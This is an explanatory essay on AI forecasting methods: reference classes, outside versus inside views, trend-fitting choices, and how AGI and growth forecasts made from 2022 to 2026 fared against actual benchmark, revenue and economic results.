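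Von Foerster's population curve stayed accurate for more than thirty years of new data before it failed. Few AI forecasts will ever face such a long test. An economist who expected richer families to have fewer children had reason to doubt the curve while it was still accurate. Sarma and colleagues point out that no AGI forecast has come due that could show how reliable the methods are, so forecasters can only test them on nearer events such as benchmark scores.

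Success on held-out data is probably the best guide to the next year or two, when the causes of a trend have little time to change. For forecasts decades ahead, a good explanation of the trend matters more.

### The 2008 debate over tested ideas

In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias, whether a single AI might suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. He attributed much of the gap to the ideas each of them trusted.

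Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Weak Inside View*, argued that the right method depends on the problem. Engineers could calculate the path of the first moon rocket before launch because they could predict each part precisely. Someone planning an ordinary project does better to ask how similar projects turned out, since unforeseen troubles are common and planners are too optimistic. But when the underlying causes have changed, people who look for similar cases only end up arguing about which cases are similar. He thought the best anyone could do then was to reason about the causes and draw loose, non-numerical conclusions, such as that progress should speed up.

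He applied this to Moore's law. He would not bet against someone who extended it from 2008 to 2015, when human engineers would still be designing the chips. To extend it past the arrival of designers who think a million times faster, a forecaster has to assume that their speed makes no difference.

Hanson answered Yudkowsky that people always understand new things through *abstractions*, which are descriptions that keep some features and ignore the rest. Someone packing a hammer cares about its size and weight, while someone hanging it as decoration cares about its colour and texture, and neither description is deeper than the other. Hanson preferred abstractions from the economics of growth because hundreds of researchers had spent decades checking them against data, while Yudkowsky had worked out his own. Hanson's rule was to test ideas on familiar cases before applying them to distant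 ones. He later repeated this criticism of AI risk discussions in *Vet Abstractions*.

In *Whence Your Abstractions?*, Yudkowsky objected that someone has to decide which things to group together before testing anything. Grouping human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI under one name comes close to assuming they will behave alike.

Yudkowsky also argued that one historical record can support several explanations that predict different futures. Moore's law might depend on the passage of time, on growing investment, or on the efforts of researchers who think at human speed. Suppose chips double in speed after every two years of research. While people do the research, the record can't show whether progress depends on calendar time or thinking time. If the researchers then start running on the chips, speed still doubles every two years if calendar time matters, but if thinking time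 matters, the doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, and the speed becomes infinite within four years.

Hanson replied that it is easy to find a model in which something explodes. A start-up could list many models of demand for its product, find that half lead to billions in profit, and present itself as an excellent investment. Investors would not be persuaded, because very few million-dollar investments have returned billions. This is a good argument against counting models as if they were historical cases. But there is no similar record of economies whose researchers could be copied or sped up, so the base rate he wanted does not exist for AI.

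Yudkowsky then asked how many new assumptions someone could add to a tested model before it became an untested one. Hanson had published a model of an economy with machine workers without discussing minds faster than human ones. He defended it as a simple version of a standard model, in which one quantity of labour covers both the number of workers and how fast they think.

Hanson's rule helps protect against invented mechanisms. But economists tested their growth models on economies in which people did the thinking, so those tests are weak evidence about what happens when that changes. Hanson himself gave a 25–50% chance that his sequence of growth modes would not continue roughly as before.

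### What counts as an outside view?

Much of the evidence for the outside view comes from experiments on everyday planning. In one, people who described exactly where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who were only asked for a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. In another, students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, which was also when they said they had finished similar work.

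Yudkowsky discussed these results in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010). He accepted that they justify using a student's past essays to forecast the next one, because it resembles the past essays about as much as those resemble one another. He did not think they justify using the invention of farming to forecast self-improving AI, because the two differ too much. He particularly disliked people using the phrase "outside view" to suggest that further argument was pointless. Hanson protested that he had engaged with Yudkowsky's arguments more than most people had. He also described outside and inside views as ends of a continuum, with outside views relying on surface features whose value is widely known and inside views on longer chains of inference.

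*Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a 2005 mailing-list exchange, includes a proposal for forecasting events that seem to have no reference class. Researchers could collect past predictions of events that someone had called unprecedented, and see how many came true and how long they took. The reply was that if no class is immediately obvious, nobody can make one up and call it an outside view. The proposal would at least produce data, but the result would depend on which predictions the researchers included. A list made up mostly of religious prophecies would presumably give a much lower rate than one made up mostly of predictions about machines.

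Kokotajlo argues in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) that "outside view" has come to mean too many things. He had heard people use it for extending trends, averaging several methods, trusting experts, correcting for bias and dismissing ideas that sound weird. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. He thought people were crediting all these methods with experimental support that only reference classes had.

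Kokotajlo listed Cotra's biological anchors both as something people call an outside view and as something they call an inside view. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats her forecast as an inside view and contrasts it with Davidson's outside view. Kokotajlo recommended dropping both terms and naming the method instead.

One reader, in a critical review of *Taboo "Outside View"*, replied that people also misuse words such as "truth" and "entropy", and that remembering to take an outside view had often improved their predictions. The same reader had found that telling people to avoid the term tended to make conversations worse. Another reader still used "outside view" and "inside view" to distinguish arguments based on patterns from arguments based on mechanisms. Kokotajlo stood by his advice to avoid the term but agreed that much depended on how this worked in practice,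 and suggested a poll.

A broad outside view can be useful even when it provides no frequency. Some people have argued that AI reached insect-level intelligence at about the time computers matched an insect's brain, so human-level AI should arrive at about the time computers match a human one. This argument depends on a judgment about when AI reached insect level, which Bostrom had already placed in the 1970s when he wrote in 1998. If experts have also judged much weaker systems to be insect-level, that is a reason to trust the judgment less.

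Kokotajlo's advice is still worth following in AI forecasting because it takes so little effort. A reader can check the reasoning of a forecaster who says "I extended world output since 10,000 BCE", but not of one who says only "on the outside view".

### Reference class tennis

*Reference class tennis* is Yudkowsky's name for a dispute in which each side answers the other with a reference class that suits its own view. A blogger called taw classed belief in the Singularity with other beliefs that a new world is coming, and gave that class a success rate of zero. Someone replied by classing scepticism about the Singularity as a belief that the future will be just like the past, and gave that class a success rate of zero too. Hanson classed the Singularity with farming and industry, and expected the whole economy to speed up. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky offered a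 class containing the origin of life and the beginning of human design, which suggested that people who expect things to continue much as before will look absurdly cautious.

Yudkowsky pointed out that people would learn little about how to choose a reference class even after seeing the outcome. If nothing happened, they would say AI had resembled a failed prophecy. If the whole economy sped up, they would say AI had resembled farming. If a single AI took off alone, they would say it had resembled the origin of life.

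One forecaster can also use two reference classes that point to different dates. Hanson's growth record suggested that a faster growth mode would be well overdue within a century. Yet in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he thought AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several. Both forecasts could be right if something other than AI, such as computer copies of human brains, started the next growth mode.

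*The Outside View isn't magic* argues that people no longer need to debate which reference class to use once someone can explain the cases. For example, if a government rewards schools for higher test scores, some schools will raise scores without teaching better, because they can. Predicting this doesn't require deciding whether schools belong in the same class as factories in a planned economy. The post rejects the long trends of Kurzweil and Hanson because they have few data points, which Kurzweil and Hanson may have selected, and because each transition already has a reasonable explanation of its own. A commenter replied that Hanson's last three transitions might share a cause, such as changes in how innovations spread. A shared cause would make the class much more convincing, but it would need evidence beyond the three transitions themselves.

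*Multitudinous outside views* adds that every reference class depends on a model of what matters. To forecast the survival of Kim Jong Un, North Korea's leader, a demographer might look at North Korean men of his age, while a political scientist might look at dictators. If the class includes only dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Libya's Gaddafi died after giving up his nuclear programme, Kim is its only member.

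People who argue about which reference class to use are usually disagreeing about causes, and they can make more progress by debating those causes openly. Taw, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed partly about whether AI can speed up its own development. Researchers can measure that, as METR began to do with its eight-hour research task.

### How each choice pushes the date

Forecasters have to use existing measurements. Most benchmarks contain tasks with checkable answers, where AI improves fastest, so forecasters who treat the scores as measures of general ability will expect AGI too early. Using a convenient measurement can also make forecast dates too late, as happened when Cotra used a figure from image recognition to estimate algorithmic progress.

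Dramatic cases are easier to remember and find, so many samples include too many of them. AI Impacts, which looked for sudden progress, found large, robust jumps three or four times as often as Sempere's less selected sample suggests. A forecaster who uses the higher rate will give too much probability to a sudden leap, and so to early dates. Lists of famous inventions have a similar effect because they leave out the failures.

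Choosing the window after seeing the data can mislead a forecaster. Forecast dates will be too early if the window covers only a boom, or too late if it covers only a lull. Kwa and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used in AI training doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. That is about 11.5-fold growth a year, while Epoch AI estimates 3.6-fold for 2020 to 2025. Over six years, the earlier rate multiplies computation by more than two million and the later one by about two thousand.

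Forecasters can also choose which models to include. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) projects AI capabilities to 2030 from METR's data, but fits the curve to only the 10 of 32 models with "gpt" in their names. This leaves out every Anthropic model, as well as OpenAI's o1 and o3, and keeps five versions of GPT-4. A model's name is a poor reason to include it, though it is not obvious whether this choice raises or lowers the forecast.

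Even the method of scoring a curve can favour one answer. Ge and colleagues report an average squared error of 27 for their S-curve on METR's data and 340 for METR's exponential. But they measured errors in the time horizon itself, whereas METR had fitted its curve to the horizon's logarithm. Suppose a curve makes a 160-minute horizon 10% too short and GPT-2's two-second horizon a hundred times too long. The errors are 16 minutes and about three minutes. Once squared, the 10% error counts more than twenty times as much as the hundredfold one. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the two scores were not directly comparable, and that they had tested their curve on the same data they fitted it to. Choosing an S-curve on this basis pushes forecast dates later. When they fitted separate S-curves for base models and reasoning, the steepest point for reasoning fell on 6 June 2026, exactly a year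 after that of their single curve.

A forecaster may also consider too few types of curve. Roodman's equation has nothing between exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity at a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes other possibilities. If dy/dt = y · log(y), growth is doubly exponential, which is faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity. Kurzweil thought that long-run data already showed this kind of growth. If dy/dt = e^y, growth stays below any hyperbola until the last moment but still reaches infinity at a finite date. Leaving out the doubly exponential curve makes an explosion look like the only alternative to exponential growth, which pushes forecasts towards early and extreme outcomes.

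Series that stop growing tend to disappear from the evidence. A forecaster who judges the reliability of trends only from technologies that kept improving, as in Farmer and Lafond's sample, will be too confident that an AI trend will continue and will usually expect AGI too early. Benchmark scores, however, often stop rising when models have mastered the test. Forecasters can reasonably replace a test for that reason, but not because models are failing to improve on it.

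Finally, a forecaster may search for a class that supports an existing belief. Someone who expects AGI soon can extrapolate the trend in time horizons, and someone who doubts it can point to electricity or to decades of failed predictions. This biases the forecast towards the existing belief and makes the forecaster more confident in it, because the class looks like independent evidence. One protection is to choose the test before seeing the results, as Epoch AI did for its eight curves.

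### Combining several histories

Kahneman guessed that Flyvbjerg would tell forecasters to look at several reference classes. If the statistics agree, the forecast is probably about right, and if they don't, the forecaster needs to think more. The approaches in the table disagree, so many forecasters take a weighted average.

Suppose past inventions suggest a 9% chance of AGI by 2036 and a benchmark trend suggests 90%. If *w* is the weight on past inventions,

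combined chance = w × 9% + (1 − w) × 90%

Weighting the two histories equally gives a chance of about 50%, while putting 80% of the weight on past inventions and 20% on the trend gives about 25%. Changing the weights matters more here than improving the lower estimate, since doubling that estimate from 9% to 18% would raise the second result only to 32%. The 50% and 25% figures mainly reflect doubt about which history to believe, as neither history gives those chances on its own. Someone making plans may therefore need to prepare for either history being the right guide.

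Forecasters can adjust the weights by how well each class predicted past events. They multiply each weight by the probability of what happened under that class, then rescale the weights to total 100%. Suppose the weights are 80% and 20%, and AI passes a test that it had a 10% chance of passing under the first class and a 60% chance under the second. The products are 0.08 and 0.12, so the new weights are 40% and 60%. If the two forecasts for 2036 stay the same, the combined chance rises from 25% to 58%.

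This works only when the classes lead to different predictions about something we can already check. Davidson's count of failures gives no probability for a benchmark score. He could lower the weight of versions that predicted AGI by 2020, but as long as the only evidence is that AGI has not arrived, reweighting will favour versions that predict a later arrival.

A simple average also ignores what each model is good for. In the comments on *Multitudinous outside views*, the post's author, a superforecaster, recalls that some fellow forecasters built their own models of asset prices from historical data. The author instead used the probabilities implied by the prices of options, which are contracts whose value depends on future asset prices, and scored far better. Averaging in the other forecasters' predictions would have made the author's forecast worse.

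Averaging helps most when errors are independent. If *k* forecasts each have a typical error of *σ* years and the correlation between any two errors is *ρ*, the typical error of their average is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

If four forecasts each have a typical error of ten years and their errors are independent, their average has a typical error of five years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average has a typical error of 9.2 years, and even a thousand such forecasts would only reduce it to 8.9. The formula also assumes that forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late. If every forecast is ten years too late for the same reason, the average is also ten years too late.

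Something like this happened with the forecasts from computation. Cotra's median was 2052 and Davidson's compute-centric model gave 2043, which average to about 2047. Both assumed that algorithms would improve much more slowly than they did. With Epoch AI's figures, Davidson's model gave 2030, which is earlier than both original forecasts, so no average of the two could have produced it.

Running one model many times has the same weakness. *Multitudinous outside views* describes forecasters who simulated a COVID epidemic a hundred times with different infection rates and got a narrow range of deaths. Every run left out the same things, such as schools reopening or people having less contact as cases rose.

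Sarma and colleagues treat the recent move towards earlier AGI dates as a stronger signal because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models, though they add that all these methods have significant limitations. The methods are probably less independent than they look, since survey respondents and market traders can read the compute-based forecasts and see the same new AI models. To test how much the agreement strengthens the evidence, a forecaster can list the assumptions that several forecasts share, change one in all the forecasts at once, and see how far the average forecast moves.

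## Which choices have forecast best so far?

Nobody can yet score most forecasts of AGI or an economic explosion, because the predicted dates are still in the future. But forecasters have also predicted test scores, spending and revenue for 2024, 2025 and 2026, and many of those results are now known.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. The general public and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments) underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. The heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, though Todd thinks only slightly. His rule of thumb is that what they promised within six months took six to 18 months.

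Several of these forecasts come from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed since June 2025. Its 339 experts include leading computer scientists, economists and AI company staff (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). One question was about FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a mathematics doctoral student several days. The median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected 90% or more by then, but AI reached 94% in September 2026.

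Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and was more bullish than most. The table compares his forecasts with more typical ones. Annualised revenue is the current rate of sales projected over a full year.

| Measure and date | Typical forecast | Todd's forecast | What happened |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | – | 32% | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), end of 2026 | 14% | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
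| METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours | 6 hours | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% | – | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $225 billion (leading companies) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Forecasts missed by much more on test scores than on use of AI at work. The median expert did not expect AI to score 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro until the end of 2030, but Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. The revenue figure in the "typical" column comes from superforecasters, whose forecast was too low by at least 10%. Todd's own revenue forecast may turn out too high.

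Todd's verdict on company leaders is debatable. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one hit among the five predictions it had settled by September. The misses include Elon Musk's prediction of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Under a strict deadline, a prediction that comes true a year late counts as a miss, but Todd's rule would allow for the delay. The site also collects the "loudest" predictions, which are a poor sample of what company leaders expect.

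Todd blames his low forecasts on two choices. The first was the window of past data. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. The second was the functional form. He had not fully appreciated that on a steady exponential trend, a score takes as long to rise from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%. Starting at 4%, five more steps take the score to 14% if each adds two points, but past 100% if each doubles it. Scores can't exceed 100%, so the growth must eventually slow, but a forecaster who adds two points at a time will be far too low long before then.

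### The 2022 tournament

An earlier contest produced the same kind of error. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought 80 superforecasters and 89 experts together for four months to predict risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They worked in teams and had to write down their reasons. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the 172 questions. These are the probabilities that the two groups gave to what AI went on to achieve:

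| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---:|---:|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups' forecasts were too low, and the superforecasters' were lower on every question. But across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public.

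The typical member of each group did not beat either of two simple rules, assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat trend extension. This is decent evidence for extending trends, though it comes mostly from outside AI. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

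Superforecasters have underestimated AI progress before. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran forecasting contests on benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023, and Sarma and colleagues report that professional forecasters on the Hypermind platform underestimated progress by the widest margins. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, were the best calibrated. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had corrected their forecasts, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

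The tournament's forecasts of investment were also low. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) compares them with Epoch AI's figures. The superforecasters' median for the computing cost of the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024 was $35 million. Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-4's training had cost about $50 million by August 2022, two months before the tournament closed, though the participants couldn't have known that. But they also expected spending to grow by only 6–11% a year, while extending the historical trend gave 34–91%.

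That difference can move a forecast by decades. Epoch AI's model was much like Cotra's, but it estimated the computation AI needs from scaling laws instead of brains. Its median year for transformative AI was 2036 with historical trends for spending and algorithms, and 2065 with the superforecasters' numbers for those inputs. Cotra came much closer than the superforecasters on spending, and was late mainly because of algorithms.

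### Did base rates make the forecasts low?

The reasons participants wrote down only partly support the idea that superforecasters went wrong by taking the outside view. The idea is plausible because superforecasters are known for starting from base rates, and bold predictions about AI have a poor track record.

Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* collects arguments from the tournament teams. One team reported that its members who expected advanced AI soon were projecting from recent models, while the others took a "long view" in which people had been making over-optimistic predictions about AI for about 75 years. Other teams cited Kurzweil's failed predictions. These forecasters were using past predictions as a reference class, which pushed their dates later.

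Most of the other arguments for late dates were about how AI works. Teams wrote that deep learning would need new breakthroughs, that training data would run out, and that the last few per cent of the problem would be the hardest, as with driverless cars. These are inside views, and none of them depends on a base rate.

On algorithmic efficiency, one team wrote that "base rate thinking does not help much with this question". Extending the current rate gave a forecast above the median, so everyone at or below the median was assuming that progress would slow. Some participants defended this assumption by saying that very high growth rates tend to fall. That is a kind of base rate, taken from fast-growing things in general, but it led them to forecast below the current trend.

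The same superforecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, so it also seems unlikely that they are cautious in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the expert panel, explains one of his forecasts step by step in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous math problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Mayland noted that the seven had been open for about a hundred years on average and that mathematicians had solved one. That is one success in roughly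 700 problem-years, which implies a chance of about 4% that anyone solves one of the remaining six in the next five years.

He gave AI a 40% chance by 2030. He was influenced most by a public statement from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company might be a year and a half from a solution. The median superforecaster and the median expert both gave about 20%. That now looks too low, but it was about five times the base rate, so the base rate can't have been the main reason their forecasts were so low.

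So the claim that base rates caused the low forecasts is largely an inference from who made them. Many low forecasters wrote that they expected a fast trend to slow down, for various reasons. But people may write down reasons that had little to do with how they chose a number, so this is limited evidence of what caused the forecasts. A better test would be to show some forecasters the long history and others only the recent trend, then compare their answers.

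### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Forecasters who expect rapid AI progress have sometimes predicted too much and sometimes too little. Around the start of 2025, the newsletter AI Digest collected predictions for the end of that year from 421 people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes them as fairly junior, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

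Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Todd, forecasting later that year, expected 32% a full year after that. They were also almost exactly right about a set of open-ended machine-learning problems. They were 12 to 20 points too low on tests of computer use and cybersecurity, and seven points too high on SWE-bench Verified, where they expected 88% and AI reached 81%. People who expected human-level AI after 2030 did about as well as those who expected it sooner, so forecasting next year's scores well is only weak evidence that someone's date for AGI is right.

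The forecasters did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Part of the revenue error came from an out-of-date starting figure, but many forecasters had also extrapolated two- to threefold annual growth, and revenue grew almost fivefold.

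*AI 2027* gives a more detailed test because it contains many numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that events had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so a year of real progress matched about eight months of the scenario. By July, with more data, they had raised the estimate to about 75%. Todd puts it at 70–90%.

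The scenario most clearly overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. It predicted that scores would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%, so the rise was about a fifth of what was predicted. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months late, and growth in computation was mostly on pace. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. By September 2026, the scenario's revenue figure of $38 billion for the largest AI company was far too low, since Anthropic had about $65 billion.

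The grade for the time-horizon forecast depends on which curve counts as the prediction. The graph originally shared contained an error, and actual time horizons rose at 66% of the pace it showed. They rose at 104% of the pace of a central path from the model behind the scenario. A strict grader would use the 66% figure, because readers in 2025 saw the faulty graph. The 104% figure is more relevant to whether the underlying method worked.

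Even the overall 65% depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within each category, such as benchmarks or revenue, and then across categories. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, because nearly half of them concern computation. The grade can also change quickly. In February they judged that AI was speeding up research less than the scenario had assumed, but by November, after METR's report on Anthropic, they put AI research five months ahead of the scenario.

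### Output has not exploded

A different choice has forecast economic growth best, which is to extend the steady growth of the past century and a half. That trend implied that 2026 would look much like the years before it, and so far it has.

American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate of 25 November (Axios, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026). That is only one quarter, and part of the growth came from companies building data centres. If AI were already doing a large share of the work, output per hour should be growing faster than usual. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that it was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of its range over the past two years.

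The economist Jason Furman (2026) separates these effects in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*. He estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by only about 0.3% so far, because most of the money goes on imported equipment. Adding the stock market boom brings the total to about 0.6%. He calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

These figures count against the long-run curves if we read them literally. On Roodman's smooth curve, which reaches infinity in 2047, the formula from earlier gives

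growth in 2026 = 1 / (0.55 × 21) = 8.7%

The world economy is growing at about 3%. Hanson's preferred model expected almost 6% by 2020 and more since.

The results so far are much weaker evidence about forecasts based on AI's abilities. Todd expected most of the economy to "continue pretty much as normal for a while", and most forecasters he scored also expected no large effect on output or jobs by now. Narayanan and Kapoor, who compare AI with electricity, would expect the same. Because people who disagree about the 2030s all expect an ordinary 2026, an ordinary 2026 wouldn't show which of them is right. The superforecasters, who did worst on benchmarks, may still do well on economic effects. In a survey after the 2022 tournament, they gave only a 3% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in any year this century.

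Revenue may soon connect the two kinds of series. An annual rate of $100 billion is about a thousandth of world output, so it can grow several-fold without showing up in growth figures. If it tripled every year from July 2026, it would reach $2.7 trillion in three years, more than 2% of world output today. Some of that would replace other companies' sales instead of adding to output, but by then either revenue growth will have slowed or economists should be able to see its effects in national accounts.

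### How much can a short record settle?

Many of the capability forecasts that failed may have failed for the same reason. If the four AI results in the 2022 tournament were independent, the probability of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 according to the superforecasters' forecasts and about 1 in 500 according to the experts', which would favour the experts by a factor of about 65. But faster progress in language models probably caused all four. If the four results always came together, their joint probability could be as high as that of the least likely one, the Olympiad medal, which the superforecasters put at 2.3% and the experts at 8.6%. That would favour the experts by less than a factor of four.

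The scoring also covers a period in which progress sped up, which makes forecasts based on the shortest window and the steepest curve look best. Extending the 2012–2018 growth in training computation, by contrast, would have produced a forecast about a thousand times too high six years later. Forecasts based on recent data have been the most accurate since 2021, but those years amount to one or two trials of the rule "use the latest trend", and the rule failed in the trial before that.

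Organisers also need questions that somebody can settle, which favours questions about benchmarks over vaguer ones such as whether AI can run a project. Even a precise rule can produce an odd result. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by December 2027, and called this "woefully off" after OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026. More than a thousand AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 had given a median date of about 2054 for a result of that kind. Yet the panel's question requires the institute that awards the prize to recognise the solution, which it won't do until at least two years after publication. Mayland had read that rule and gave 2% for 2027. Both forecasts will probably be scored as right, although neither forecaster expected a solution so soon.

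None of these results directly tests a forecast for 2040 or 2100. Accuracy over two or three years also seems to give little indirect guidance about which long-range forecasts to trust, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy so far and their views on risks by 2100. Some of the long-range answers were inconsistent. The superforecasters gave growth above 15% a 3.8% chance of happening by 2070 but only a 3% chance by 2100.

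The tournament's next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts in the field gave it 9%.
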